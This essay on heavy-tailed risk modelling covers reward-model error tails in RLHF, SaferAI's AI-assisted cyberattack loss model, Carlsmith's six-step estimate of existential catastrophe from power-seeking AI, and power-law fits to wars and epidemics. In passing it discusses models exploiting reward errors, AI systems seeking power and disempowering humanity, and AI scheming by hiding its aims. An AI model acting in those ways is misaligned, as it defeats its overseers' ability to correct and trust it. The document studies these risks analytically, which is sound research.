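
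Another remedy is to replace KL with a penalty that reacts more strongly to rare answers becoming common. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose the Rényi divergence, whose version of order 2 is

ln Σ P(x)²/Q(x)

In the earlier example, this value is about 4.6 for the changes at both 1,000 and a million, so going further out no longer reduces the penalty for the extra reward. With a tail index of 1.5 instead of 2, however, the penalty would again shrink towards zero. Zhang and colleagues prove their guarantee for tails that fall like e^(−x^θ), which are thinner than any power law. They cite Kwa and colleagues for heavy tails in reward-model scores, although the 2024 measurements suggested light ones.

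### Training that stops before the optimum

The pessimistic theorems show that bad models exist within a small KL distance, but not that training will find them. RLHF reinforces answers the model has produced. If the extreme reward belongs to a one-in-a-trillion answer, a training run that samples a billion answers has about a 0.1% chance of producing it, unless training first makes similar answers more common. Kwa and colleagues themselves think reward and KL divergence are more likely to grow together, in which case true value could grow too.

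They are less optimistic about the common practice of adjusting β to hold the KL divergence near a fixed target. They argue that with heavy-tailed error, a model that already earns large rewards from errors gains more by making those errors larger than by improving its ordinary answers. The argument relies on a simplified model with three adjustable quantities, so it is less secure than the theorems.

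Stopping training early also has risks. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that a bad answer can slow training even if its reward is lower than the best answer's. If its reward is above the model's current average, the model may move towards that answer and stall there. The reward error that causes this can be quite small, so measuring the tail would not reveal it.

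## Losses from AI-assisted cyberattacks: bounded distributions for unbounded harm

Nobody has been able to observe the far tail of a reward model's errors, but losses from cyberattacks are better documented, and the records suggest a heavy tail. Yet one of the most detailed models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, from the research organisation SaferAI, uses a distribution with a fixed maximum for damage.

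### Four factors and nine experts

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. For each kind they multiply four factors:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

One of the nine is ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, in which criminals steal and encrypt a company's files and demand payment. The model assumes that, without AI, 10 criminal groups would each make 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million in damage per success. That makes 128 successful attacks and a loss of $102 million a year.

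These baseline figures come from published statistics and case studies. To estimate how AI would change them, Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. The experts considered five levels of AI ability, each defined by the hardest test task the AI could solve. Each expert estimated ten factors at every level, making 50 estimates in total. For each estimate, they gave a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contained the true value. They then discussed their answers and gave a second set.

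The experts did this only for ransomware against smaller businesses. For the other eight kinds of attack, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five security specialists with different backgrounds. A human expert looked through the results for implausible values.

SaferAI tested this kind of review once. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the team falsified three of the twelve baseline probabilities in one scenario before sending it to a reviewer, who objected to all three. But the reviewer knew that some values might be false, and the test covered only probabilities, not the number of attackers or the damage, which are much harder to judge.

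### From answers to distributions

If an expert is 90% confident in a range, and the remaining 10% is split evenly between the two sides, the ends of the range are the expert's 5% and 95% quantiles. A fitting program then looks for a distribution that matches these quantiles and the expert's best guess, which it treats as the most likely value.

Probabilities are modeled with beta distributions. In the ransomware baseline, the file-encryption step has a best guess of 80% and a 90% range from 60% to 90%. A beta with a = 16 and b = 5 fits this well, with a peak at 79% and a mean of 76%.

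Quantities such as damage have no natural upper limit, so Murray and colleagues use a PERT distribution, which is a beta stretched between a minimum A and a maximum B. If M is the most likely value, the mean is

mean = (A + 4M + B)/6

This fixes the shape of the underlying beta distribution. Its two parameters are 1 + 4(M − A)/(B − A) and 1 + 4(B − M)/(B − A), which always add up to 6.

The fitting program sets A and B, not the experts, and it keeps A above zero. The shape is so restricted that B can never be more than about 2.2 times the 95% quantile. An expert who gives $4 million as the top of a 90% range has therefore ruled out any value above $8.9 million, probably without knowing it. A PERT also can't match a 90% range whose top is more than about 44 times its bottom, although experts may well be that unsure about the number of future attackers.

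Murray and colleagues chose these distributions partly because experts tend to report the most likely value rather than the mean, and both distributions can be fitted to it. They also chose the beta because it can be skewed in either direction, its limits exclude impossible values, and it remains a beta when updated with trial results using Bayes' rule. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* mentions the gamma and lognormal as alternatives for costs, but leaves them out to keep the model simple.

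Analysts using a PERT can also easily mistake a mean for a most likely value. In the ransomware baseline, the recovery cost is $650,000, with a 90% range from $300,000 to $1.5 million. The $650,000 is based on a survey average, but using it as the most likely value of a PERT gives a mean of about $830,000, 27% higher than the survey average.

### Sampling one expert at a time

Monte Carlo simulation combines the fitted distributions. Each run picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values.

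People who expect more attackers may also expect more damage, and sampling one expert at a time preserves this correlation. A simpler program might lose it by taking the number of attackers from one expert and the damage from another. Suppose an optimist expects 10 groups and $0.5 million in damage per group, and a pessimist expects 40 groups and $2 million per group. Their expected losses are $5 million and $80 million, which average $42.5 million. If the program mixed their answers, half the runs would combine one expert's high number with the other's low one, and the average would fall to about $31 million.

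The model draws the success rate of attacks and the number of criminals attempting them independently within each expert's answers, so it doesn't preserve every correlation. For example, if attacks turn out to succeed more often than an expert thinks, more criminals will probably attempt them.

### How the ranges affected the results

The experts disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues point out that this may be partly an artefact, since a probability can't rise above 100% while the number of attackers can keep growing.

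The simulated experts followed the same pattern. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the estimates are multiplied, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in total loss were sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts'.

The total based on human answers was so skewed that more than three quarters of the simulated results fell below the mean. A lognormal distribution has this property only if its 95th percentile is more than about 85 times its 5th. A product of several bounded quantities can therefore look heavy-tailed over a wide range, even though it has a maximum.

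Even the simulated experts' answers gave a wide 90% range for the expected annual loss in this scenario, from $8.8 million to $1.7 billion with the best AI of October 2025.

For ransomware against large companies and espionage by states, the simulated experts' answers implied that this AI would reduce the expected loss below the no-AI baseline. Murray and colleagues give two causes. The simulated experts wrote that AI tools could mislead attackers and slow them down, and they often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had.

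A narrower range lowers the mean of a right-skewed PERT because the mean depends on the minimum and maximum as well as the most likely value. In the recovery-cost example, the fitted maximum of about $2.2 million is much further from the most likely value than the minimum is, which raises the mean to $830,000. Suppose a simulated expert keeps the best guess of $650,000 but gives a range from $500,000 to $800,000. The mean falls by about 22%, to $650,000. Even if the expert raised the best guess by a fifth, to $780,000, a symmetric range around it would still give a lower mean than the original. If the means for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage each fell by 22%, with every best guess unchanged, the expected loss would fall by about half.

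So the estimated effect of AI mixes a change in the best guess with a change in the stated uncertainty. To separate them, an analyst could ask the same simulated experts to estimate the baseline too, or ask them directly for the ratio between the values with and without AI.

### One answer, two distributions

To see the effect of the upper limit, suppose an expert thinks the average damage from a successful attack is most likely $400,000, with a 90% range from $200,000 to $4 million. A PERT distribution with a minimum of $60,000 and a maximum of $8.1 million can match all three numbers. A lognormal fitted to the range has a median of $0.89 million and a σ of 0.91. Its most likely value is $390,000, so it also matches the range and is close to the expert's most likely value.

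| | PERT | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely value | $0.40 million | $0.39 million |
| Median | $1.35 million | $0.89 million |
| Mean | $1.62 million | $1.35 million |
| 99.9% quantile | $6.3 million | $14.9 million |
| Chance of more than $10 million | zero | 0.4% |

Both distributions put 90% of the probability between $200,000 and $4 million. The lognormal's 99.9% quantile is more than twice the PERT's, but the PERT has the higher mean because it puts more of that probability in the upper part of the range. A bounded distribution therefore doesn't always underestimate the expected loss. For a range like this one, the choice of distribution matters mainly for estimating extreme losses.

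### Recorded losses

A PERT distribution understates the mean and the tail when losses are as skewed as actual cyber losses. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) fitted a lognormal to recorded losses and found a mean about 160 times the median, higher than 90% of all losses. A lognormal with that ratio has a σ of about 3.2, and its 99.9% quantile is nearly 19,000 times the median. A PERT with the same most likely value and 95% quantile would have a maximum of about 420 times the lognormal's median and a mean of about 70 times that median, less than half the lognormal's mean.

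Some researchers find even heavier tails. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) applied the Hill estimator to losses from 2008 to 2020. In nearly all business sectors and risk categories, it found tail indices below 1, which imply an infinite mean. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites two other studies that put the index between 0.6 and 0.7. If these estimates are right, insurers cannot set a premium by averaging past claims.

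The lognormal and the infinite-mean results conflict less than they seem to. For a lognormal with σ = 3.2, the survival function near the 95% quantile falls like that of a Pareto with index 0.65. The index rises to 0.84 near the 99% quantile and passes 1 only within the largest 0.2% of losses. An analyst who estimated a tail index from the largest few percent of losses could conclude that the mean is infinite even if every loss came from a lognormal.

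Direct comparisons haven't settled which distribution best fits cyber losses. *Cyber Risk Assessment for Capital Management* (2022) found that a lognormal fitted three kinds of loss better than a Weibull or a Pareto. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) found that a generalised Pareto fitted better than a normal or lognormal. Both used scores that add up over all losses, so ordinary incidents may have determined the results. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) avoids choosing a single family by fitting the body and the tail together, each with its own shape. It also finds a very heavy tail in a large cybercrime dataset.

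*Cyber Risk Taxonomies* (2024) started from 165,545 records in a widely used commercial database and had to drop all those without a positive recorded loss. If companies are more likely to disclose large losses than small ones, the remaining records are not a fair sample.

The distribution of losses also changes over time. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study 2025* (2025), which uses a later version of the same database, reports that the median loss rose 15-fold over about 15 years, from $190,000 to nearly $3 million. Its measure of extreme losses rose only fivefold, to $32 million, and so fell from about 34 times the median to about 11 times. A single distribution fitted to all those years would mix several different distributions, which can make the spread look wider than it was in any one year.

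SaferAI's model relies on averages, which are unstable when the tail is this heavy. Its ransomware baseline cites estimates of the mean ransom payment from $0.55 million to $2.7 million. In one survey it cites, the mean rose from $1.5 million to $3.9 million in a single year. Part of the variation comes from differences in who was surveyed, but some of it is what one would expect from a few enormous payments.

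### Events with many victims

Most of the losses above fell on single organisations. Insurers worry more about one event that hits thousands at once, such as a flaw in software that everyone uses. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, looked for a power law in such events. Using a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024, they found more than 150 incidents with at least two victims. Because the claims don't record the full economic loss, they used the number of victims as a rough substitute, adjusted for how many claims they had from each year. All four of the period's known billion-dollar events were among the ten with the most victims, but one ranked only seventh.

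A power law with a tail index of 0.74 fitted the data, so each tenfold increase in size makes an event about 5.5 times rarer. A lognormal and a power law with a cut-off at large sizes fitted slightly better on average, but not significantly. Henderson and colleagues used the pure power law because they wanted a worst case. They estimate that an event 100 times larger than the largest in their data, costing about $200 billion, would happen once every 206 years on average.

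That figure is very uncertain. Henderson and colleagues refitted the power law to 10,000 resampled versions of the data, and the standard deviation of the resulting return times was 621 years. Averaging return times also makes the event look too rare. If one fit gives a return time of 50 years and another gives 1,000, the average is 525 years. But the corresponding yearly chances are 2% and 0.1%, which average to 1.05%, or about once in 95 years. An analyst calculating expected losses should average the yearly chances.

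The tail probably bends downwards somewhere, since the number of companies is finite. Henderson and colleagues also expect people to limit the damage. When the NotPetya malware spread in 2017, companies it had not yet infected switched off their computers. That is a reason to prefer a power law with a cut-off, though the data don't show where the cut-off is.

### Upper limits or an open tail

The best argument for an upper limit is that distributions without one produce absurd values. The businesses in SaferAI's ransomware scenario have revenues of $10 million to $50 million, so none of them can lose billions of its own money. A Pareto distribution with an index of 0.74 and no upper limit would give an infinite expected loss. But the PERT and the lognormal both exclude negative values, so that is not a reason to prefer the PERT.

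If a loss distribution is bounded, its maximum should come from something known about the victim, such as what the company is worth. In a PERT distribution, the maximum comes from the expert's range and a formula that fixes the shape. That maximum also applies to only one victim at a time, but the worst attacks spread to others.

Adding one rare, extreme outcome to the ransomware baseline could more than double the expected yearly loss. Suppose that one in 10,000 successful attacks gets out of control and causes $10 billion in damage across the economy. With 128 successful attacks a year, this would happen about once in 78 years, so many years of data would probably contain no example. It would still add $128 million to the expected yearly loss. The one-in-10,000 rate is invented, but nobody has the data to rule it out, and an expert asked about the average damage from an attack on a small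 business is unlikely to account for such an attack.

Most analysts would probably do best with a hybrid like the one Perrier proposes. For cyberattack losses, it would combine a bounded distribution for ordinary attacks with a ceiling on the rare event.

Murray and colleagues recommend something similar. They write that damage per attack probably has a fat tail, and that modelling it separately would be better than relying on experts to include it in an average.

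They also advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and suggest using the model to compare risks and set priorities. Comparisons are safer than absolute figures if the estimates being compared share the same errors. But the width of the simulated ranges helped push two scenarios below the baseline, so even the direction of an effect needs checking before anyone relies on it.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that losses exceed some amount. The model can't yet provide this, because the spread in its results reflects uncertainty about the average year's losses. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes the missing step, a second simulation loop that draws the events of a single year after the first loop draws the parameters. This would change little for ordinary ransomware, since a Poisson count with a mean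 of 128 typically varies by only about 9%. With the invented $10 billion event included, average annual losses are $230 million, but almost 99% of years would have losses of about $102 million and the rest more than $10 billion.

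## Multiplying uncertain steps to estimate the chance of catastrophe

The best-known calculation of existential risk from AI multiplies probabilities of events that have never happened, whereas SaferAI's cyberattack model multiplies quantities for which at least some records exist. The calculation comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Carlsmith considers AI systems that seek power over people because something is wrong with their objectives. He defines an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that drastically reduces how well civilisation's future could realistically go.

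### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith's argument has six steps, all of which would have to happen by 2070. He estimates the probability of each one, assuming the steps before it have happened.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
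| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying is legitimate here even if the steps are related, because for any two events

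P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

Carlsmith published the estimate of about 5% in April 2021. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10% but gave no new probabilities for the individual steps.

Moderate changes to the probability of every step can greatly change the product. Six steps at 61% each multiply to about 5%, while six at 46% give about 1% and six at 86% give about 40%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his steps, his estimate of the chance of catastrophe also ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

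### A distribution for every step

Bates (2022), in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, argued that single-number estimates leave out most of what matters. Bates wrote the essay for a contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund and posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum. The contest concerned the risk after artificial general intelligence is invented, so Bates dropped Carlsmith's first step. To exclude deliberate misuse, Bates added a step in which nobody orders the AI to do something catastrophic.

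Forty-two people from online communities interested in AI risk gave a probability for each step, and 14 of them called themselves at least marginally expert. The average answers ranged from 57% that the AI would grow to have total control to 97% that there would be incentives to build it. Multiplying the six averages gives an 18.7% chance of catastrophe.

Bates then ran a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run picks one respondent's answer at random for the first step, another for the second and so on, then multiplies the six. After 5,000 runs, the results looked like this:

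| Summary of the simulated risks | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean | 9.7% |
| Median | just under 3% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.6% |
| Share of runs with a risk below 3% | just over half |
| Share of runs with a risk of 50% or more | about 5% |

Bates chose 1.6% as the headline figure, but put more weight on the finding that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

The drop from 18.7% to 9.7% comes from a change in the type of average, not from the simulation. The 18.7% figure uses the geometric mean of the odds for each step, while multiplying the ordinary averages of the same answers gives 9.7%. The simulation did not change this mean, but it spread the results out around it.

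### Why the median falls below the mean

If the factors are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means. Making a factor more uncertain therefore doesn't change the mean of the product if the factor's mean stays the same.

Unlike the mean, the median of the product falls when independent steps are spread out around the same means. The logarithm of the product is the sum of the six steps' logarithms, and a low probability moves this sum much further than a high one can. Replacing 60% with 10% lowers the sum by 1.79, but replacing 60% with 100% raises it by only 0.51. Spreading a step out around the same mean therefore lowers the average of its logarithm. With several independent steps, the sum is roughly symmetric, so its median is close to its average and falls with it, which lowers the median of the product. If the sum were exactly Gaussian with variance σ²,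 the product would be lognormal, with a mean e^(σ²/2) times its median. Each independent step adds its own variance to σ², so this ratio grows as an analyst adds uncertain steps. The lognormal is only an approximation here, because it allows probabilities above 100%.

A beta distribution avoids that problem. Suppose the probability p of each of six steps follows a beta distribution with a = 1.5 and b = 1. Its mean is 60%, and 80% of the distribution lies between 22% and 93%. The chance that p is below x is x^1.5, so −ln p has an exponential distribution with a rate of 1.5.

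We first assume the six steps are independent. The mean of the product is then 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. The sum of six exponentials follows a gamma distribution, as it did for the wait until the sixth incident. Here its median is 3.78, so the median of the product is e^(−3.78), or 2.3%.

Now suppose that one unknown fact determines the probability of all six steps, so that they always have the same probability p. The product is p⁶, and the chance that it is below x is x^(1/4). The product's median is 0.5⁴, or 6.3%, and its mean is 1.5/(1.5 + 6), or 20%.

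| Summary of the risk | Independent steps | Perfectly correlated steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.7% | 20% |
| Median | 2.3% | 6.3% |
| Geometric mean | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Chance that the risk is below 3% | 57% | 42% |
| Chance that the risk is above 50% | 0.07% | 16% |

An analyst could report anything from 1.8% to 20% without changing any step's distribution. The geometric mean is the same in both columns because it depends only on the average of each step's log probability, so it can't show whether the steps are correlated. Weaker positive correlations would normally give a mean between 4.7% and 20%.

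### Which summary answers the question

The overall probability of catastrophe is the mean of the distribution over possible risk levels. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, the overall probability is 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9%. Someone who acted on the 9% figure would refuse a bet that wins $80 if a catastrophe happens and loses $20 otherwise, although the bet is worth $5 on average. If a catastrophe would cause a fixed amount of harm, the expected harm is that amount times the mean probability.

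Bates took the method from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens when simple estimates suggest there should be many civilisations. In that paper, the uncertain product is a number of civilisations, and the question is how likely that number is to be below one. A wide distribution can have a mean of thousands and still put a lot of probability below one, so the spread helps explain why we see no aliens. In the AI case, however, the product is already a probability, and the overall chance of catastrophe is its average.

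Bates accepted a case for the ordinary mean, but replied that the distribution matters more than any summary of it. Suppose a careless electrician wired 18% of the houses in a neighbourhood. Those houses have a 50% chance of fire each year, and the rest have a 1% chance. A buyer who knows nothing else would put the risk at about 10%, but no house has that risk. The buyer would benefit from finding out who did the wiring, because the right response to a 50% risk is to rewire or sell.

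This is a good argument for research into which world we live in, but it doesn't lower the risk for someone who has to decide before the research is done. An insurer who couldn't identify the electrician would still have to base the premium on a 10% risk.

### Disagreement between people

The house example also assumes that the spread describes facts someone could discover. Bates's spread comes from differences between respondents, who each gave only one number per step. One respondent may answer 50% because they think the outcome is as random as a coin toss. Another may answer 50% because they think the problem is either very easy or nearly impossible and have no idea which. Research could change the second person's estimate a lot and the first person's hardly at all, but the survey recorded the same answer for both.

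Mixing different people's answers within a simulation run can also distort the estimate. One commenter on the essay imagined an optimist who gives every step 10% and a pessimist who gives every step 99%. Their overall risk estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a simulation instead picks one of the two at random for each step, the mean falls to 2.6% and the median to 0.1%. Nearly all the runs then combine answers from both people and match neither person's view. SaferAI avoided this by drawing all the factors in a run from the same expert.

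The effect is large in the real survey too. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers, the mean was 17.3% instead of 9.7%, though missing answers may account for a little of the difference. The geometric mean of the odds rose only from 1.6% to 2.3%. Bates considered correlation the essay's biggest limitation but thought it probably didn't overturn the conclusion. That judgment is fair for the claim that low-risk worlds are common, but much less convincing for the overall probability, since the mean nearly doubled.

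### One cause behind several steps

Even one person's estimates can go wrong if the steps share a cause. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI systems are very hard to control. If they are, each of two steps has a 90% chance of happening, and if not, each has a 10% chance. Each step then has an overall probability of 50%, and multiplying these gives 25%. The true chance of both is half of 81% plus half of 1%, or 41%. Carlsmith's formula gives 41% only if the forecaster notices that the second step's probability rises to 82% once the first has happened. Carlsmith lists failing to adjust for this among the likely biases of his method, because it is hard to imagine fully what one would believe after learning that the earlier steps had happened.

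There are specific reasons to expect failures to share causes. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether techniques for making AI systems behave as intended would fail under the same conditions. If so, adding a second technique protects less than multiplying the two failure rates suggests. The analysis is theoretical and covers only a sample of techniques, so forecasters can't get the correlations they would need from it.

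*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of ten research papers, each with evidence that an AI system is not scheming (hiding its real aims). If each paper had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in 10 million. But if all ten rely on one theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 5% chance that the theory is false in a way that invalidates them all, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%.

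Checking that every pair of steps is independent isn't always enough to justify multiplying their probabilities. When two fair coins land, any two of these three events are independent: the first coin shows heads, the second shows heads, and the two match. Multiplying the three probabilities gives an eighth, but all three events happen together a quarter of the time.

### Routes that the list leaves out

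A product of steps covers only the scenarios in which every step happens. Carlsmith therefore calls his figure a lower bound, even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in his second step. He would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases. He leaves out catastrophes in which people use AI to seize power. His fourth step also does not easily cover a system that gains control slowly and legally without causing $1 trillion of damage.

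In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reject using a single chain of multiplied probabilities for every route to catastrophe. They treat misaligned AI, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive pressure as separate ways a catastrophe could start, since each needs different conditions. Human misuse, for instance, could do severe harm through a system with little autonomy. Their framework shows what a complete model would have to include, but they give no probabilities, so it can't be used to estimate how much such a model would change the total.

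The change could be substantial. If the main route has a 5% chance and three others have independent chances of 2% each, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95 × 0.98³ = 10.6%

The result can also depend on whether the steps being multiplied lead to catastrophe or to survival. In Carlsmith's list, catastrophe requires six things to happen, but someone more pessimistic could say that survival requires solving six problems. If the chance of solving each problem has the beta distribution from the worked example, the mean chance of survival is 4.7% and the median is 2.3%. Greater uncertainty then lowers the median chance of survival, which makes AI look more dangerous rather than safer.

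### The Analytica model

In 2023, the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project published an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument, built in the modelling software Analytica. Users can enter their own probabilities or choose those of the experts who reviewed Carlsmith's report. The median reviewer's answers imply a risk of about 9%.

To represent disagreement, the model fits a distribution to the reviewers' answers for each step. It treats the logarithm of the odds as Gaussian, which keeps every probability between 0 and 1, and lets users vary the spread. Increasing the spread around Carlsmith's own numbers lowered the median risk from 5% to about 0.75% but barely changed the mean. The mean fell slightly because the modellers held each step's median fixed instead of its mean. They concluded that the apparent fall in risk was an illusion for anyone asking how likely a catastrophe is.

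They dealt less fully with correlation. The mean of a product of two uncertain quantities is

E[xy] = E[x] E[y] + cov(x, y)

where E is the mean and cov is the covariance, which is positive if x and y tend to be high together. The modellers acknowledged that the covariances are probably not zero, but the model treats the steps as independent.

The model includes a separate estimate for arguments outside Carlsmith's list. It is based on broad comparisons, such as how humans displaced other species and how often past predictions of doom came true. Users choose how much weight to give it. If the six steps give 5% and the comparisons give 20%, equal weights produce 12.5%, while giving the steps three times the weight of the comparisons produces 8.75%. Choosing weights makes the user's judgement explicit, but the model provides no way to check which weights are right.

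*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* recommends handling correlation with Bayesian networks, which set out how the probability of each event depends on its causes. The example with two steps and a hidden difficulty is a very small Bayesian network. The paper also lists copulas, which are formulas that link several distributions without changing any of them individually. The two columns of the six-step table differ only in their copula. Both methods require estimates of how strong the links are, and for a catastrophe that has never occurred, these would again come from expert judgement.

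### Checks without an outcome

Sensitivity analysis changes the inputs to see how far the answer moves. In a product, halving any step halves the result, so the steps that matter most are those that could change by the largest factor. Raising Carlsmith's last step from 95% to 100% barely changes the total, but raising either of his 40% steps to 80% doubles it to about 10%. In Bates's survey, removing the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question raised the headline figure from 1.6% to about 7%, so a few extreme answers had a large effect on the result. Merging steps until four remained hardly changed the headline figure, but it made the lowest risk estimates less common.

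A coherence check tests whether someone's answers agree with each other, though consistent answers can still be wrong. Bates also asked respondents for the overall risk directly and got an average of 23.2%, fairly close to the 18.7% from multiplying the steps. Among self-described experts, the direct estimate averaged 39.1% and the multiplied one 29.6%. Carlsmith reworded his argument with three steps instead of six and got 65% × 35% × 20%, or 4.6%. He doubts that this removes much bias, since he was already used to thinking in six steps.

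Analysts can also compare estimates from different sources. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares language models' estimates with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The language models' mean and median are both about 10%, while the researchers' median is 5% and their mean is 16.2%. The language models' estimates are therefore higher than the researchers' by median but lower by mean. The middle 90% of estimates ranged from 3.5% to 15.8% for language models and from 0% to 70% for researchers. The closer agreement among language models is weak evidence that they are right, because they learn from much of the same text.

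A test of fit would compare the predicted probabilities with what happened, and none of these checks does that. Carlsmith chose 2070 partly so that many of his readers would live to see his claims confirmed or refuted, and some of the earlier steps could be settled sooner. But even the final outcome may be only weak evidence about the overall probability. If 2070 arrives without a catastrophe, a forecaster who said 1% will have given that outcome a 99% chance, and one who said 5% will have given it 95%, so the result would favour the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.04.

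## Extrapolating from recorded wars and epidemics to human extinction

Unlike an AI catastrophe, wars and epidemics have happened many times, and historians have estimated the deaths from most of the large ones. Some analysts fit a distribution to those deaths and extend it to the size of the whole human population. They then adjust the result for whatever is new about a particular danger. This method is relevant to AI because two of the ways AI might kill very large numbers of people are by worsening a war and by helping someone design a disease.

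Extrapolating from recorded wars to human extinction means going far beyond the data. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, put the deaths in the Second World War at about 73 million, or 3% of the people then alive. The deadliest conflict in their data relative to population, the wars of China's Three Kingdoms period, killed about 19%. There are no data between 19% and 100%, so any estimate of extinction risk depends on the tail shape the analyst assumes.

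### Fitting a power law and testing it

Software will fit a power law to any set of positive numbers, whatever distribution they came from. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) sets out a procedure that also tests the fit.

Fitting a power law begins with choosing a threshold m, because few quantities follow a power law over their whole range. For each possible threshold, the analyst fits a power law to the events above it and measures the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative curves. The analyst then chooses the threshold with the smallest such gap.

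For n events above the threshold, with sizes xᵢ, the most likely tail index is

α = n / Σ ln(xᵢ/m)

and its standard error is about α/√n. Suppose four wars killed 15,000, 20,000, 40,000 and 200,000 people, and the threshold is 10,000. The logarithms of 1.5, 2, 4 and 20 add up to 5.48, so α is 4/5.48, or 0.73, with a standard error of 0.36. This is the Hill estimator, which other researchers used for reward models and cyber losses.

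Many people instead draw a histogram on logarithmic axes and fit a straight line to it. Clauset and colleagues tried this on 10,000 simulated values with a true tail index of 1.5. Depending on the width of the bars, the line gave 0.39 or 0.19, while the formula gave 1.50. (They quote the exponent of the density, which is one higher than the tail index.)

The analyst then tests the fit by simulation, generating a few thousand artificial data sets that follow the fitted power law above the threshold and resemble the real data below it. The analyst fits a power law to each one, and the p-value is the share of them with a larger gap between data and fit than the real data. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less. A high p-value means only that the data don't rule out a power law. With 100 observations or fewer, the test usually fails to reject a power law even when the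 data came from a lognormal or exponential distribution.

The last step is therefore to compare the power law with other families, using the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

R = Σ ln(f₁(xᵢ)/f₂(xᵢ))

Here f₁ is the fitted power-law density and f₂ is the fitted density of a rival distribution, such as a lognormal. A positive R favours the power law. To check whether the sign of R could be due to chance, the analyst divides R by an estimate of how much it varies by chance.

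Clauset and colleagues applied these methods to 115 wars between 1816 and 1980, measured by battle deaths per 10,000 people in the warring countries. Seventy wars were above the threshold, and the tail index was 0.7, give or take 0.2. The power law passed the simulation test with p = 0.20. Of the alternatives, only the exponential was clearly wrong. The likelihood ratio slightly favoured the lognormal over the power law, but a difference that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.46).

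So the tail is heavy, but the data don't show whether it is a power law, which is the usual result. Of the 24 data sets that Clauset and colleagues examined, 17 were consistent with a power law, but the evidence was convincing for only one, the frequencies of words in a novel. They could rule out the lognormal for only one, the sizes of web downloads. Which distribution is right matters because extinction lies far beyond the data, where families that fit equally well can differ enormously, as the first section showed.

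### The mean-excess plot and past epidemics

Another common check is the mean-excess plot. For each threshold u, it shows how far events above u exceed it on average:

e(u) = E[X − u, given X > u]

For an exponential distribution, e(u) is the same at every threshold. For a Pareto distribution with α above 1, it equals u/(α − 1), so the plot is a rising straight line. With α = 1.5, events above 1 million exceed that threshold by 2 million on average, and events above 10 million exceed theirs by 20 million. For a quantity with an upper limit, the curve eventually falls to zero.

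If α is 1 or less, the true mean excess is infinite, but any sample gives a finite value, so the plot still rises. Its right-hand end is also very noisy. At a threshold equal to the second-largest event, the plotted value is the difference between the two largest events.

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) studied deaths from major epidemics over 2,500 years. They concluded that the distribution of deaths is extremely fat-tailed, meaning it follows a power law in the far tail, and that epidemics are potentially an existential risk. Their evidence included a mean-excess plot and the ratio of the largest death toll to the total. If the mean is finite, this ratio should shrink towards zero as events accumulate.

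Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics, from the plague of Athens to COVID-19. He fitted a lognormal distribution, cut off below 1,000 deaths, and simulated 72 epidemics from it. The simulated data gave the same pattern as the real data on both of Cirillo and Taleb's tests. The largest-to-total ratio for a lognormal shrinks as events are added, but with a spread this wide, 72 events are too few to show the decline.

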